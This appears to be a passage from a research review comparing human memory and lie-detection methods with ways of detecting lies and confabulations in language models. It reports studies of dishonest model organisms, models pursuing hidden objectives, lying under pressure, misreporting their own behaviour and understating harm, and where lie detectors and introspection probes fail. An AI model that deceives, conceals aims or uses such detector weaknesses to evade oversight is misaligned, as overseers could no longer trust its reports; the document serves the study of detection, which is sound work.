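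A week later, another experimenter claimed to have watched a video of the session and asked each student to describe three tasks on camera, for about five minutes each. The first was the unusual task the student had performed. The second was a task the student had not performed, though the experimenter claimed the video showed it. Students who couldn't remember it had to picture the room and the table, and then try harder to remember. The experimenter said the researchers had forgotten to include the third task, and asked the student to pretend to have done it.

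A trained judge decided that 51 of the 76 students had some memory of the suggested task. Nineteen had a full memory, meaning they said they remembered the task and described doing it. The other 32 had a partial memory, meaning they gave details of doing it without clearly claiming to remember. Keeping only these 51 students left 153 transcripts, three from each. Two experienced CBCA judges rated the transcripts on 16 criteria, leaving out those that did not apply to harmless tasks. The table below gives the average totals and the ratings for two criteria, each rated from 0 to 2.

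| | True | Suggested | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score out of 32, all 51 students | 11.39 | 9.58 | 10.62 |
| Total score, partial memory | 12.02 | 9.59 | 10.88 |
| Logical structure, partial memory | 1.77 | 0.73 | 1.72 |
| Logical structure, full memory | 1.55 | 0.89 | 1.66 |
| Lack of memory, partial memory | 1.17 | 1.72 | 0.86 |
| Lack of memory, full memory | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0.95 |

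Across all 51 students, true accounts scored reliably higher than suggested ones but only marginally higher than fabrications (*p* = 0.05). Fabrications also scored reliably higher than suggested accounts, so by this measure lies looked more like the truth than honest mistakes did. Length can't explain this, because the suggested accounts were the longest, averaging 428 words, compared with 405 for true accounts and 363 for fabrications.

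Among the 19 students with full memories, the totals did not differ reliably between any two kinds of account. Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues conclude that CBCA loses much of its power when a false memory is convincing. The review *False memories in forensic psychology* (Pérez-Mata and Diges, 2024) also finds that true and false memories can become indistinguishable once a person firmly believes the suggested event happened.

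The second experiment is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. Nineteen students are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and the researchers found no reliable difference in the pattern of scores between the full and partial groups. The published averages also imply that suggested accounts scored about 9.6 in both groups, so the gap between true and suggested accounts was smaller in the full-memory group only because its true accounts scored lower. The first experiment fits the conclusion better. Accounts of the false event scored 12.81 among people with full memories and 7.86 among those with partial ones, although the partial group had only seven people.

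The full-memory group matters most for the comparison with confabulation, because its members are the most likely to have believed what they said. On a scale from 1 to 7, these students rated the clarity of the suggested task at 4.24 and that of the task they were pretending to have done at 2.72. Students with partial memories rated the suggested task at only 2.19, lower than the pretended one (3.20). Some of them may just have been describing what they supposed they must have done, after an experimenter insisted that a video showed it.

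These self-ratings distinguished false memories from fabrications, which the total CBCA score did not. But the experimenter had told the students not to make up their answers to this questionnaire, and a real liar would have good reason to make them up. Students also reported the most cognitive operations for the task they had really performed, which contradicts one prediction of reality monitoring theory.

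### Admitting a gap in memory

The total score is a poor way to tell a false memory from a lie, because differences on individual criteria offset each other. Suggested accounts were less logical than fabrications, which lowered their totals, but contained more admissions of memory failure, which raised their totals. Students with partial memories scored 1.72 for "lack of memory" in their suggested accounts and 0.86 in their fabrications. For those with full memories, the scores were 1.55 and 0.95.

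CBCA counts such admissions as a sign of truth, but they were more common in the suggested accounts than in the true ones. The first experiment showed the same tendency. Admissions may therefore be better evidence that the speaker is sincere than that the event happened. In *Sensory information in children's statements of sexual abuse*, they were about equally common in statements that experts considered credible (27.4%) and in statements they did not (26.5%).

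The usual explanation is that liars avoid admitting lapses because they think it will make them look unreliable or evasive. Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues point out that someone with a false memory has no reason to avoid such admissions. Maier and colleagues tested the claim about liars by asking 135 people to imagine that they would lose their job unless they could invent a convincing excuse for being late. Participants rated how including each criterion would affect their credibility, from −2 (less credible) to +2 (more credible).

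Participants expected admitting a lack of memory to hurt their credibility only slightly (average −0.21, *d* = −0.19). They expected much more harm from spontaneous corrections (−0.92) and unusual details (−0.97). The excuse was about that same morning, so forgetting would have looked odd. Maier and colleagues suggest that liars might even welcome memory lapses when describing something from years ago, since everyone knows that memories fade. The participants were also only imagining a lie, and might have behaved differently in front of a real boss.

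Liars' reluctance is therefore probably too weak to explain the whole difference in the experiment. The instructions are another possible explanation. When students couldn't remember the suggested task, the experimenter kept pressing them, which gave them several chances to say so. For the fabricated task, the experimenter asked them to pretend and to give as much detail as possible, so students who complied had little reason to mention gaps.

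The experiment has other limits. The students always fabricated last, after practising on two similar tasks. They had also seen all the materials a week earlier and could borrow details from the tasks they had really performed. Both advantages would have made the fabrications more convincing. The researchers gave the students no incentive to be believed, so the experiment hardly tested what people do when they have something to hide.

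The two judges agreed only moderately on individual criteria, with an average kappa of 0.53 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed better on the totals, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.76. The researchers had not predicted how suggested and fabricated accounts would differ, and they compared them on 15 criteria, so a few differences could have arisen by chance. The difference in admissions among students with partial memories is probably too large to be due to chance. Among those with full memories, the overall test across the three kinds of account was not significant. The result is promising, but a single admission would be very weak evidence of whether a particular witness was lying.

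### Text with no event behind it

Most statements by language models do not describe anything the model has perceived. When DeepSeek-V3 gave a date for Adam Kalai's birthday, it had no memory of the birth, detailed or vague, to draw on. A bare date also contains almost nothing to score. CBCA needs a long account in the speaker's own words, which rules out most of the short factual questions that researchers use to study hallucination.

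When a model writes a long account, the effort of inventing detail doesn't limit it the way it limits a person. Someone who makes up a robbery has to think of a detail such as a ringing phone and remember to mention it again next time. A model can add a phone, a smell of diesel and a line of dialogue as easily as it can leave them out. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) found that people who judged invented stories by their level of detail did no better than chance once a language model had rewritten the stories.

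The closest studies of machine-written text measured related properties but did not apply CBCA. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) describes two of them in its survey of earlier work. Markowitz and colleagues found that fake hotel reviews written by language models were more analytical in style and more positive in emotional tone than real ones. Another study found that GPT-3.5's answers were long, detailed and clearly organised and kept strictly to the question, while people wandered off the subject.

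Such answers would probably score high on the CBCA criteria of logical consistency and quantity of details, and low on unstructured production and superfluous details. This would hold for both true and false answers, because these features reflect how the model usually writes. A human judge who took consistency and detail as signs of truth would trust almost everything the model wrote.

Machine text has recognisable features. *MAiDE-up* (2024) collected 10,000 real hotel reviews and 10,000 written by a model, split evenly across ten languages. People struggled to tell them apart, but trained classifiers did so accurately, helped by differences in style, structure and meaning. However, every real review came from a person and every fake one from a model, so a classifier could succeed by recognising machine writing. To detect false statements, it would have to separate true and false text written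 by the same model.

In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) used a classifier trained on Reddit posts to estimate how story-like the replies were in three dialogue datasets, each with some replies labelled "hallucinated". In all three, the hallucinated replies were more story-like on average than the truthful ones, with scores of 0.620 against 0.518, 0.658 against 0.561, and 0.655 against 0.638. If being story-like is a sign of real experience, as the Undeutsch hypothesis might suggest, these results are the opposite of what we would expect.

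These results are weaker evidence about models than the first two differences suggest. People wrote the replies in the first collection, and people and older models wrote those in the second. The third is the only collection in which a model, ChatGPT, wrote all the hallucinated replies, and the difference there was about a tenth of a standard deviation. If the scores were normally distributed, that would give an AUROC of about 0.53, barely better than guessing. The labels also record only whether a reply was accurate, not what its author knew, so even a large difference could not have separated confabulations from knowing misstatements.

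Admissions of ignorance help identify honest testimony in people because an honest speaker mentions gaps without being asked. That explanation doesn't apply to language models, although this criterion might seem the most likely to carry over because it appears to depend more on sincerity than on perception. Models learn when to say "I don't know" from training, and Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks reward a guess over an admission. A confabulating model can therefore give an account as free of gaps as a practised liar's, and a model instructed to deceive can just as easily add a few convincing lapses of memory. Researchers would have to test a particular model to establish whether its admissions mean anything.

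Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues' design would be a good way to do so. Many models now work as agents that carry out long series of tasks and log each step. A logged step is the nearest thing they have to a perceived event. Researchers could ask an agent to describe a step it had taken, a step the user wrongly insisted it had taken, and a step it was instructed to make up, in random order and many times over. The log would show which steps had happened, so the researchers would not need an expert to judge whether an account was true.

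## Whether models can report the origin of what they said

Asking a witness where a detail came from is useful because people can often tell what they saw from what they made up. Asking a language model the same question is useful only if its answer depends on how it produced the statement. Otherwise the model will answer just as fluently, but its answer will also need checking. Researchers have tried several versions of the question, the simplest of which is taken almost unchanged from the psychology of memory.

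### Who supplied the word

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) used a word-pair task much like the one Garrison and colleagues gave people. On half the trials, the model received both words of a pair and had to copy the second. On the other half, it received only the first and had to come up with a second. It then rated how closely the words were related, labelled the second word "external" (supplied in the prompt) or "internal" (its own), and gave its confidence in that label from 1 to 6.

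They tested six models with freely available weights. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, each in a standard form and a form trained to run at lower numerical precision. The other two were Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4, a larger model that uses only part of its network for each token.

In the first experiment, the models judged each word soon after writing it, either in the same reply or a couple of turns later. All six correctly identified every word they had come up with themselves, but their scores on supplied words ranged from 100% down to 47.9%, for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma in the version with several turns.

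Many of these errors arose because the model had failed to copy the supplied word before it judged the source. In the single-reply version, the same Gemma model wrote down a different word on 63.2% of the trials with a supplied word. If that word was its own and it answered "internal", it was arguably right. Copying errors don't explain all the mistakes, though, because in the version with several turns the model answered "internal" for almost half of the words it had copied correctly. Its perfect score on its own words may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to answer "internal".

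The second experiment added a delay. Within one conversation, the model first worked through 10 or 20 pairs, then judged the sources of the same number of words. In half of the conversations, it also received feedback after each answer on whether the answer was right. Ranjan and colleagues ran 200 conversations for every combination of model, list length and feedback.

| When the model judged the word | Own words correct | Supplied words correct |
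|---|---|---|
| Straight away | 100% | 47.9% to 100%, depending on model and format |
| After a delay, without feedback | 38.46% | 76.34% |
| After a delay, with feedback | 56.68% | 56.50% |
| After a delay, all conversations | 47.57% | 66.42% |

Without feedback, the models attributed more than 60% of their own words to the user. People show the same externalisation bias, and Ranjan and colleagues think the explanation may be similar, namely that supplied words carry richer perceptual features. This seems doubtful, because a language model receives supplied words as tokens, just like its own earlier output, with no voice or typeface. The models may instead have switched from favouring "internal" to favouring "external" when the task changed.

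### Accuracy, bias and confidence

Percentages are hard to interpret when answers are biased. A model that always said "external" would get every supplied word right and every word of its own wrong, without telling them apart at all. Psychologists deal with this by calculating a measure of sensitivity called *d′*:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

Here a hit means the model calls one of its own words "internal", and a false alarm means it calls a supplied word "internal". The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on a normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A model that guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates, however biased it is toward one answer, so its *d′* is 0.

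For example, the averages without feedback give a hit rate of 0.3846 and a false alarm rate of 1 − 0.7634 = 0.2366. The corresponding values of *z* are −0.294 and −0.717, so *d′* is about 0.42, which is a very weak ability to tell the two kinds of word apart. The same calculation for the averages with feedback gives 0.33. Feedback made the two percentages almost equal by removing the bias, but it did not make the models as a group any better at the task.

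These pooled values hide large differences between models, so Ranjan and colleagues calculated *d′* for each conversation and then averaged. Without feedback, most models were close to zero. With feedback on the short lists, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma averaged −0.95, so it mostly swapped the two labels. A model can only mislabel words this consistently if it can tell them apart, so a wrong report about origin doesn't always mean that the information is missing.

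Llama 3.3 70B did far better than the others. On the short lists, its average *d′* was 2.01 without feedback and 2.28 with it. Each of these conversations had only ten judgements. Because *z* is infinite for rates of 0 and 1, the researchers used a standard correction, which gives a perfect conversation a score of 2.77 and one with a single mistake 2.06. Llama therefore made about one mistake in ten without feedback and slightly fewer with it.

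With feedback, the model's confidence ratings separated correct judgements from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.34, which is worse than guessing (0.5). The model tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

Among supplied words alone, feedback made the model's confidence a better guide to accuracy, so the low overall score doesn't show that its confidence had stopped indicating which individual judgements were sound. Ranjan and colleagues attribute the low score to differences in confidence between the two kinds of word. If a model is surer about supplied words but makes more of its mistakes on them, its overall score can fall below 0.5 even though its confidence is informative within each kind. The calculation also has to leave out conversations without mistakes, which were common for Llama.

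Even so, a tester who trusted only Llama's most confident reports would have done worse than one who ignored confidence. Across all six models, in conversations that had both right and wrong judgements, average confidence in the right ones and the wrong ones differed by only 0.001 points on the six-point scale.

### What the word-pair task leaves out

In both experiments, the conversation shows who supplied each word, because the user's message either contained the second word or had a blank there. Mistakes after the delay are therefore failures to find or use information in the context window, rather than failures to remember how the model came up with the word. Some early turns may also have dropped out of the longest conversations, because Ranjan and colleagues left the context length at their software's default setting.

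The label "internal" covers everything that comes from the weights. It is correct both when a model recalls "Hardy" to complete "Laurel and" and when it answers with an arbitrary word, having recalled nothing. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, "internal" would have been the right label each time. It would also have been right if the model had recalled the true date and given it, or recalled it and given another.

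A perfect score would therefore show only that a model can tell its words from the user's. A low score is more informative, because a model that can't do this is unlikely to report accurately on anything subtler. But none of the six models was near the frontier in 2026, so the best current systems may score higher.

### Words put in a model's mouth

Researchers can also ask a model whether it meant to say something. Software that calls a language model can write the beginning of the reply and let the model continue, a technique called prefilling. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used prefilling to put words into the replies of Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey asked the model to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind, but prefilled its answer with a random word such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant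 to say that word or had said it by accident, and it usually answered that it was an accident.

Claude Opus 4.1 could have worked out that it hadn't meant to say "bread" by rereading the conversation and noticing that the word had nothing to do with the sentence. To test whether the answer also depended on the model's earlier internal state, Lindsey left the text unchanged but added a pattern of activations that represents bread while the model was processing the sentence, before the prefilled word. The model then disowned the word less often and sometimes claimed to have meant it.

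Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and also tried adding the pattern for an unrelated word to check that the effect wasn't just due to tampering with the activations. Neither this nor adding the right pattern only after the prefilled word had a similar effect. The model's report therefore roughly met the requirement for source monitoring, because it depended partly on the model's state before the word appeared, which an outsider reading the conversation could not see.

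But in the same experiment, the model also claimed a word it had not chosen and made up a reason why it had come to mind. Models' reports were unreliable even when they were asked to look for tampering. In a related experiment, Lindsey added a pattern for some concept and asked the models whether they noticed an injected thought. Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models tested, detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, even with the most effective settings.

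Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested the same ability without altering the activations. They wrote 1,527 harmless two-option questions, such as whether the model preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then inserted text supporting one of the options, as reasoning, as the start of an answer or as a complete earlier reply. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether any of its text had been inserted, it detected 9 to 35% of the insertions that went against its preference, and it never denied writing text that was its own. With the most effective prompt, it detected 95% of the inserted reasoning.

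The model's reports often did not match its behavior. In 28% of the trials with a fake earlier reply, Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference but reported that the fake reply was its own. A tester who relied on the report alone would have missed that the fake reply had not fully changed the model's behavior.

The models also judged authorship by superficial features. A mismatch in style made them more likely to disown text. When reviewing software tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim the successful attempts than the failed ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its successes. Opus 4.5 mentioned as a clue the hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in some transcripts, and removing them changed the results considerably. An outsider can fake such features more easily than the features of a human memory.

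Sometimes the prompt determines whether a model treats an earlier answer as its own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models tended to stick to an earlier answer when they took it for their own. This tendency largely disappeared when the researchers told them that another model had given the answer.

In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers calmly told fifteen models that they had chosen an option they had rejected. Six almost always objected. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim in 1.5% of trials when its earlier reasoning was still in the conversation, but in 51.7% when only its choice was. It seems to have recognised its choice largely by reading its own argument for it. Many models that resisted the false claim gave in when the researchers described their choice correctly but pressed them to change it, so testers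 should ask about origin without suggesting an answer.

None of these experiments compares a liar with a confabulator. Both produce their own words, so both could truthfully say they meant to say them. Lindsey's result supports the more basic assumption that a report about origin can depend on what happened inside the model. The prediction that a liar can name the origin of a statement relies on this assumption, but it also requires the model to distinguish an answer it had from one it invented.

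### Context or weights

Another approach is to read the origin of an answer from the model's activations. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) uses prompts that contradict what a model has learned. A prompt might state that Paris is the capital of Italy and then ask the model to complete "Paris is the capital of". If the model answers "Italy", it has used the context, and if it answers "France", it has used its weights. The researchers train a probe to predict from the activations which source the model used.

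*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) uses the same framework and adds a third label, "not defined", for answers that match neither source. Many invented answers still count as learned knowledge, because the framework defines that as whatever the model answers without the misleading statement, whether or not it is true. The framework always takes the most probable next token, so if the most probable birthday for Adam Kalai were 3 July, it would record 3 July as something the model knew.

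*LLM Microscope* (2025) tries to measure how much an answer draws on the model's weights. Its score tracks the contribution of the feedforward layers, one of the two main components of these networks. The method is based on the expectation that a model will be more confident when it uses more stored knowledge. If that is right, a low score might indicate guessing. But a confidently held misconception also comes from the weights, and the score gives no obvious way to tell it from a fact.

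These probes are tools for an outside observer, but Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested whether a model itself could report how strongly the two sources competed. They measured how strongly a true answer such as "Paris" and a false one such as "Rome" were represented across the model's layers, sorted the measurements into three groups, and showed the model some labelled examples. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B then put new examples into the right group 42 to 54% of the time, compared with about a third for random guessing.

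Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) showed in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that this does not require access to the competition inside the model. They trained simple classifiers only on the model's initial encodings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifiers received nothing else from the prompt, so they had no information about whether it contained a false statement. They still scored 50 to 57%, matching or exceeding the models' scores. Some pairs of names presumably make one answer more likely to win, and a model could learn this from the examples without observing itself.

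Even a perfect detector of this kind would be of limited help with a suspected lie. If an operator's instructions supply a false birthday and the model repeats it, the detector would show that the date came from the context, but reading the instructions would show that too. If the model makes up the date, the detector would trace it to the weights whether or not the model knew the real one. Most disputed statements originate with the model, as in the second case.

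### Asking a model whether it lied

Researchers can also ask a model whether its own statement was a lie. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of 32 model organisms that were dishonest in various ways. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier*, asking each model to classify its own statements as truthful or not gave an AUROC of 0.82. Fine-tuning on unrelated examples of honesty raised this to 0.88. Several more elaborate methods, including probes, did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning. The fine-tuning also made the models more honest, raising the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when combined with certain prompts.

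Asking a model about its own statements also works reasonably well on falsehoods that no researcher planted. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested models that censor certain topics. The simplest method, asking the censored model to classify its own response, was a strong baseline.

These results fit the prediction that a model that has lied will reveal it once the question no longer rewards the lie. But the model can answer correctly without remembering that it lied. If GPT-3.5 has said that New York City is the capital of France, it can reread that sentence, recall that the capital is Paris and conclude that the statement was false. It could do the same with a sentence someone else wrote. The question is therefore a useful test of the model's factual knowledge, but weak evidence that the model can report where its statement came from.

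Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, compared what a model reports about itself with what it judges as an outsider. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. The models first answered a question neutrally and then under pressure, for instance as a spokesperson protecting a client. This type of scenario comes from Ren and colleagues. The researchers then asked either "Did you lie?" or whether the AI in the transcript had lied.

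Results depended heavily on the model. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts. Gemma 3 27B's AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.80, depending on the kind of lie and the wording, and smaller models were near chance. Some of the lies were easy to spot because one setting included explicit instructions to lie.

At every size, the models did better when they judged the transcript as an outsider. We would expect the opposite if a liar had special knowledge of where its statement came from. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role may refuse to break character when asked about itself. The models may also have done better as outsiders partly because they had room to reason. The basic question about "the assistant" let them explain their judgement and give a score from 1 to 100, while the basic question about themselves required a single letter.

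Fine-tuning helped mainly with the kinds of lie used in training. Gemma's AUROC on those kinds rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on other kinds it stayed around 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting. The models had apparently learned what particular kinds of lie look like. For example, training on denials of one ability helped with denials of another but not with false statements of fact.

One of the settings shows how easily a confabulation can be mistaken for a lie. Hopkins and colleagues gave the model examples in which a star marked the correct answer, then put a star next to a wrong answer to a question about how to record data on fish populations. The model chose the starred answer and defended it by discussing quantitative data, without mentioning the star. The researchers labelled this explanation a lie, but they also suggest that the process that writes the explanation may have no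 access to the star's effect. In that case, the model would be making up a plausible reason without hiding anything, much as people did in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments. If such a model denied lying, its denial would be sincere, but it would look exactly like a denial from a model that knew why it had chosen the answer.

The labels were uncertain. About 25% changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information about each case, and 46% were unstable in a setting that tested whether models favour their own earlier answers. Some of the original "lies" were probably random variation between answers.

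Models trained to lie don't automatically provide better labels. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that many such models do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may now represent the sky as green, or may have learned the sentence as a reflex. A post about the study, *Did You Lie?*, covers seven families of trained models and reports only limited evidence of such beliefs in most of them. If one of these models denies having lied, it may be right. Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 new models and checked their hidden beliefs in their written reasoning.

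### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried to make such reports more reliable by rewarding them separately. The news report *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes how Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after some of its answers. The model had to list the instructions and standards the answer should have met, assess how well the answer had met them, and report anything it was unsure about. Another model rewarded the confession only for being complete and accurate. This was meant to ensure that admitting a bad answer never reduced the model's reward.

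In 11 of 12 evaluations, the model confessed at least half of the times it had misbehaved. The five evaluations that concerned hallucination are the most relevant to confabulation.

| | Confessed to a hallucination | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11% | 42.2% |

These figures cover 95.3% of the cases. In those cases, the model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but it also confessed to hallucinating in about 21% of the answers where it had not.

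This seems to contradict the prediction that a confabulator cannot report where its statement came from. One possible explanation is that the model had some indication from the start that it was guessing. It would then resemble the people whom Ackil and Zaragoza forced to guess, and its answers would not strictly be confabulations.

Alternatively, the model may have discovered the problem only when it reviewed its answer. A prompt that asks for a list of failures encourages it to look for them, and the false confessions suggest that it sometimes found failures that weren't there. We can't tell from the published percentages which explanation is right, since both lead to the same confession.

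An admission that a statement was false or unsupported is not enough to identify a lie, because a model that guessed will admit this too, as will a liar with nothing left to gain. To identify a lie, we have to establish whether the model had the right answer when it gave the wrong one. Consistent with the prediction, a model also won't confess to something it doesn't know is wrong. A model that has absorbed a common misconception would repeat it and report no failure.

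The OpenAI evaluations provide less evidence about lying, because they encouraged bad behaviour in the answer but gave the model little reason to conceal it in the confession. When the researchers examined the failed confessions, they found confusion and ambiguity but no deliberate omissions, even in those from before the training. The method may have made confessions more thorough while having little dishonesty to correct.

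Researchers tested another method, self-report fine-tuning, on models that did have something to hide. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, they trained a model on only 770 examples of admitting factual errors in simple questions and answers, then gave it a hidden objective in a more complex task and questioned it. Its answers revealed whether it had a hidden objective with a score of 0.98, where 1 means perfect detection, compared with 0 for GPT-4.1 without the training. The model still pursued the objective, but it admitted this when asked. This is good evidence that a model can report an aim it has been concealing. However, the objective was in the prompt, where the model could reread it, so it was easier to report than the origin of a fact.

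Training the same weights to act and to confess could also change how the model acts. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest persona in a small add-on to the network, which stays switched off while the main model writes its answer, so the persona's training cannot affect that answer. The persona reviews the answer only afterward, so it still has to infer or recover why the main model gave it.

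### Reports made up after the fact

All these methods face the objection that the model's report is itself new text, which the model may make up like any other. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates this with a guessing game. A user asks a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Some turns later, the user asks for the number, and the model says 7. The model may have come up with 7 only when asked, though it is natural to assume that it had chosen the number at the start.

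Suppose, though, that we run the game many times with randomness off until the last question and on for the final answer. Every run reaches that question with the same text and therefore in the same state. If the final answers differ, the difference must have arisen as the model answered, so no particular run could have contained a secret 7 before then. Shkolnikov calls the mistake of assuming otherwise "deferred commitment", and it applies to reasons as well as choices. A model that says it gave a false birthday to protect someone's privacy may have come up with that motive when asked for one.

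This argument allows that models may sometimes have earlier commitments. A model could strongly favour one number from the start, and a fact stored in the weights is there before anyone asks about it. But the model's later report can't establish either without other evidence.

Models often appear to describe themselves from general knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what models said they would do in described situations with what they did. The correlation was only 0.04, but rose to 0.16 when the models were asked about AI assistants in general. The models also understated their harmful behaviour, and asking about assistants in general removed most of this bias. A model asked whether it lies may therefore answer partly from what it has read about assistants and partly from what it has learned to say about itself.

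Those questions were about hypothetical behaviour, and a model might do better on something that has just happened inside it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested this by altering the activations of eight models and asking whether anything had changed. The test included sham trials with no alteration and random disturbances of similar impact. Without specific training, none of the models did better than chance, even though the information was present in their activations. A linear probe could detect alterations from the same activations with 75 to 95.8% accuracy, and a model trained specifically to report them became almost perfect.

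Other studies have found more evidence that models can detect injected concepts. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model usually denied that a concept had been injected, but the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers shifted when one had been. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports moderate detection and no false alarms for Qwen3-235B and Gemma 3 27B with several wordings of the question. A model might claim to detect a concept only because doing so lets it talk about that concept, so the researchers also tried a wording that let it talk about any concept regardless, and one that penalised it for mentioning any. The models still detected injected concepts with both. Wordings that gave hints, or that didn't explain the experiment, produced more false alarms and fewer correct detections.

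These studies used different alterations and controls, so they don't directly contradict each other. They suggest that whether a model reports something about its internal state depends on both the state and the question. A "no" is particularly weak evidence, because a model may answer "no" even when its probabilities indicate that something happened.

A correct "yes" is not conclusive either. Singh and colleagues point out that every altered state in Lindsey's experiments on injected thoughts was also unusual, so a model could succeed by noticing that something was odd. They added a condition in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, with no direct intervention on its activations. Four open models often reported an injection here too, even though the instructions told them to distinguish the two cases. For a suspected lie, the equivalent mistake would be to treat any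 strange or implausible answer as deliberate.

Singh and colleagues argue that a report shows introspection only if the model could not have reached it from the input alone. Researchers can test answers to "did you lie?" in the same way, by giving the transcript to a reader that has the same factual knowledge but did not write the disputed statement. If the speaker has information about where its statement came from, it should do better than this reader. Hopkins and colleagues came close to this comparison when they had models judge transcripts as outsiders, and the outsiders did better. Those models' reports about their own lies could therefore have come from reading the transcript.

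## Asking again to find out what the model knows

A tester can ask a model the same question again, in other words or under other conditions but without adding information, instead of asking it about its own statement. This is called re-elicitation. A model that gives the wrong birthday for one wording but the right one for nine others evidently had the date, while a model that never gets it right probably didn't. The test doesn't require access to activations, so anyone who can use a chatbot can run it.

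### When a wrong answer counts as a confabulation

Kim and colleagues built their classification of errors on this test. They repeat a question that a model has answered wrongly, varying the wording, the instructions and the sampling settings, which control how random the choice of words is. If any reply is right, they class the error as a semantic illusion, or error despite knowledge. If no reply is right but the model replies at least once that it doesn't know, they class it as expressed uncertainty. They call an error a confabulation only if every reply is wrong and confident.

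They applied this rule to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, two fairly small open models, using trivia questions and up to 30 paraphrases of each. About ten paraphrases were enough, since labels based on ten agreed with labels based on all 30 with a kappa of about 0.8. Three other models produced similar curves. Random variation in the replies also had little effect on the labels. With fairly random sampling, Llama's replies matched word for word only 34% of the time, but the labels agreed 85% of the time.

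A paraphrase could accidentally hint at the right answer. To check, Kim and colleagues calculated log P(*A* | *V*) − log P(*A* | *Q*), which measures how much more probable the right answer *A* became when the model read the paraphrase *V* instead of the original question *Q*. The values were centred near zero for both kinds of error, so the paraphrases had not generally revealed the answer.

Under this rule, however, one right answer permanently removes a question from the confabulation class. A model that gets a question wrong in ten rewordings might still get it right in the eleventh. The share of questions classed as confabulations is therefore an upper bound on how often the model lacks the answer.

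The rule can also fail in the other direction, because a model that is guessing sometimes guesses right. If each guess is right with probability *g*, the chance of at least one right answer in *n* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *g*)ⁿ. For ten guesses at a birthday, this is about 3%. For ten guesses at a question with four options, it is 94%, so the rule would nearly always misclassify ignorance as a slip. For a typical slip in Kim and colleagues' data, Gemma answered only 17% of the 30 paraphrases correctly, and Llama 13%. Four or five right answers to an open trivia question are unlikely to be luck, but testers should report how many replies were right, not only whether any was.

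The instructions greatly affected the results. Kim and colleagues first used three instructions that asked only for an answer, then added one that invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

| | Confabulation | Error despite knowledge | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only instructions | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| With an invitation to admit uncertainty | 4% | 64% | 32% |

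Most of the apparent confabulations were therefore guesses that the model would replace with "I don't know" if the prompt allowed it. They resemble the answers people gave when Ackil and Zaragoza forced them to guess about a film. If a confabulator must be unaware that the answer is false, the 4% figure is closer to the true rate than the 36%. It may still be somewhat off, since a model might answer "I don't know" only because the prompt suggested those words.

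### Knowing an answer and still getting it wrong

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) had already separated models that lack an answer from models that have it but get it wrong. They started with what the model knew rather than with its errors, generating six answers to each trivia question from a neutral prompt. They classed a question as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none was. They set aside the rest, where the cause of an error is harder to establish.

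They then tried to make three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters get the known answers wrong. The mildest prompt asked for answers that were "entirely factual and precise". The strongest gave wrong answers to three other questions before asking the real one. Depending on the model, prompt and question set, the models got 4% to 24% of the known answers wrong. With the mildest prompt, the range was 4% to 12%. For example, when asked to be factual, Llama 3.1 8B answered "Arctic fox" to a question about Greenland's national animal, although "polar bear" was one of its known answers.

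The distinction also predicted which errors a better prompt could fix. An instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on questions whose answers the model knew, but at most 3.2% of the errors on questions whose answers it didn't know. Different models rarely made errors on the same questions, even when they all knew the answers. A tester therefore has to question the same model that made the disputed statement.

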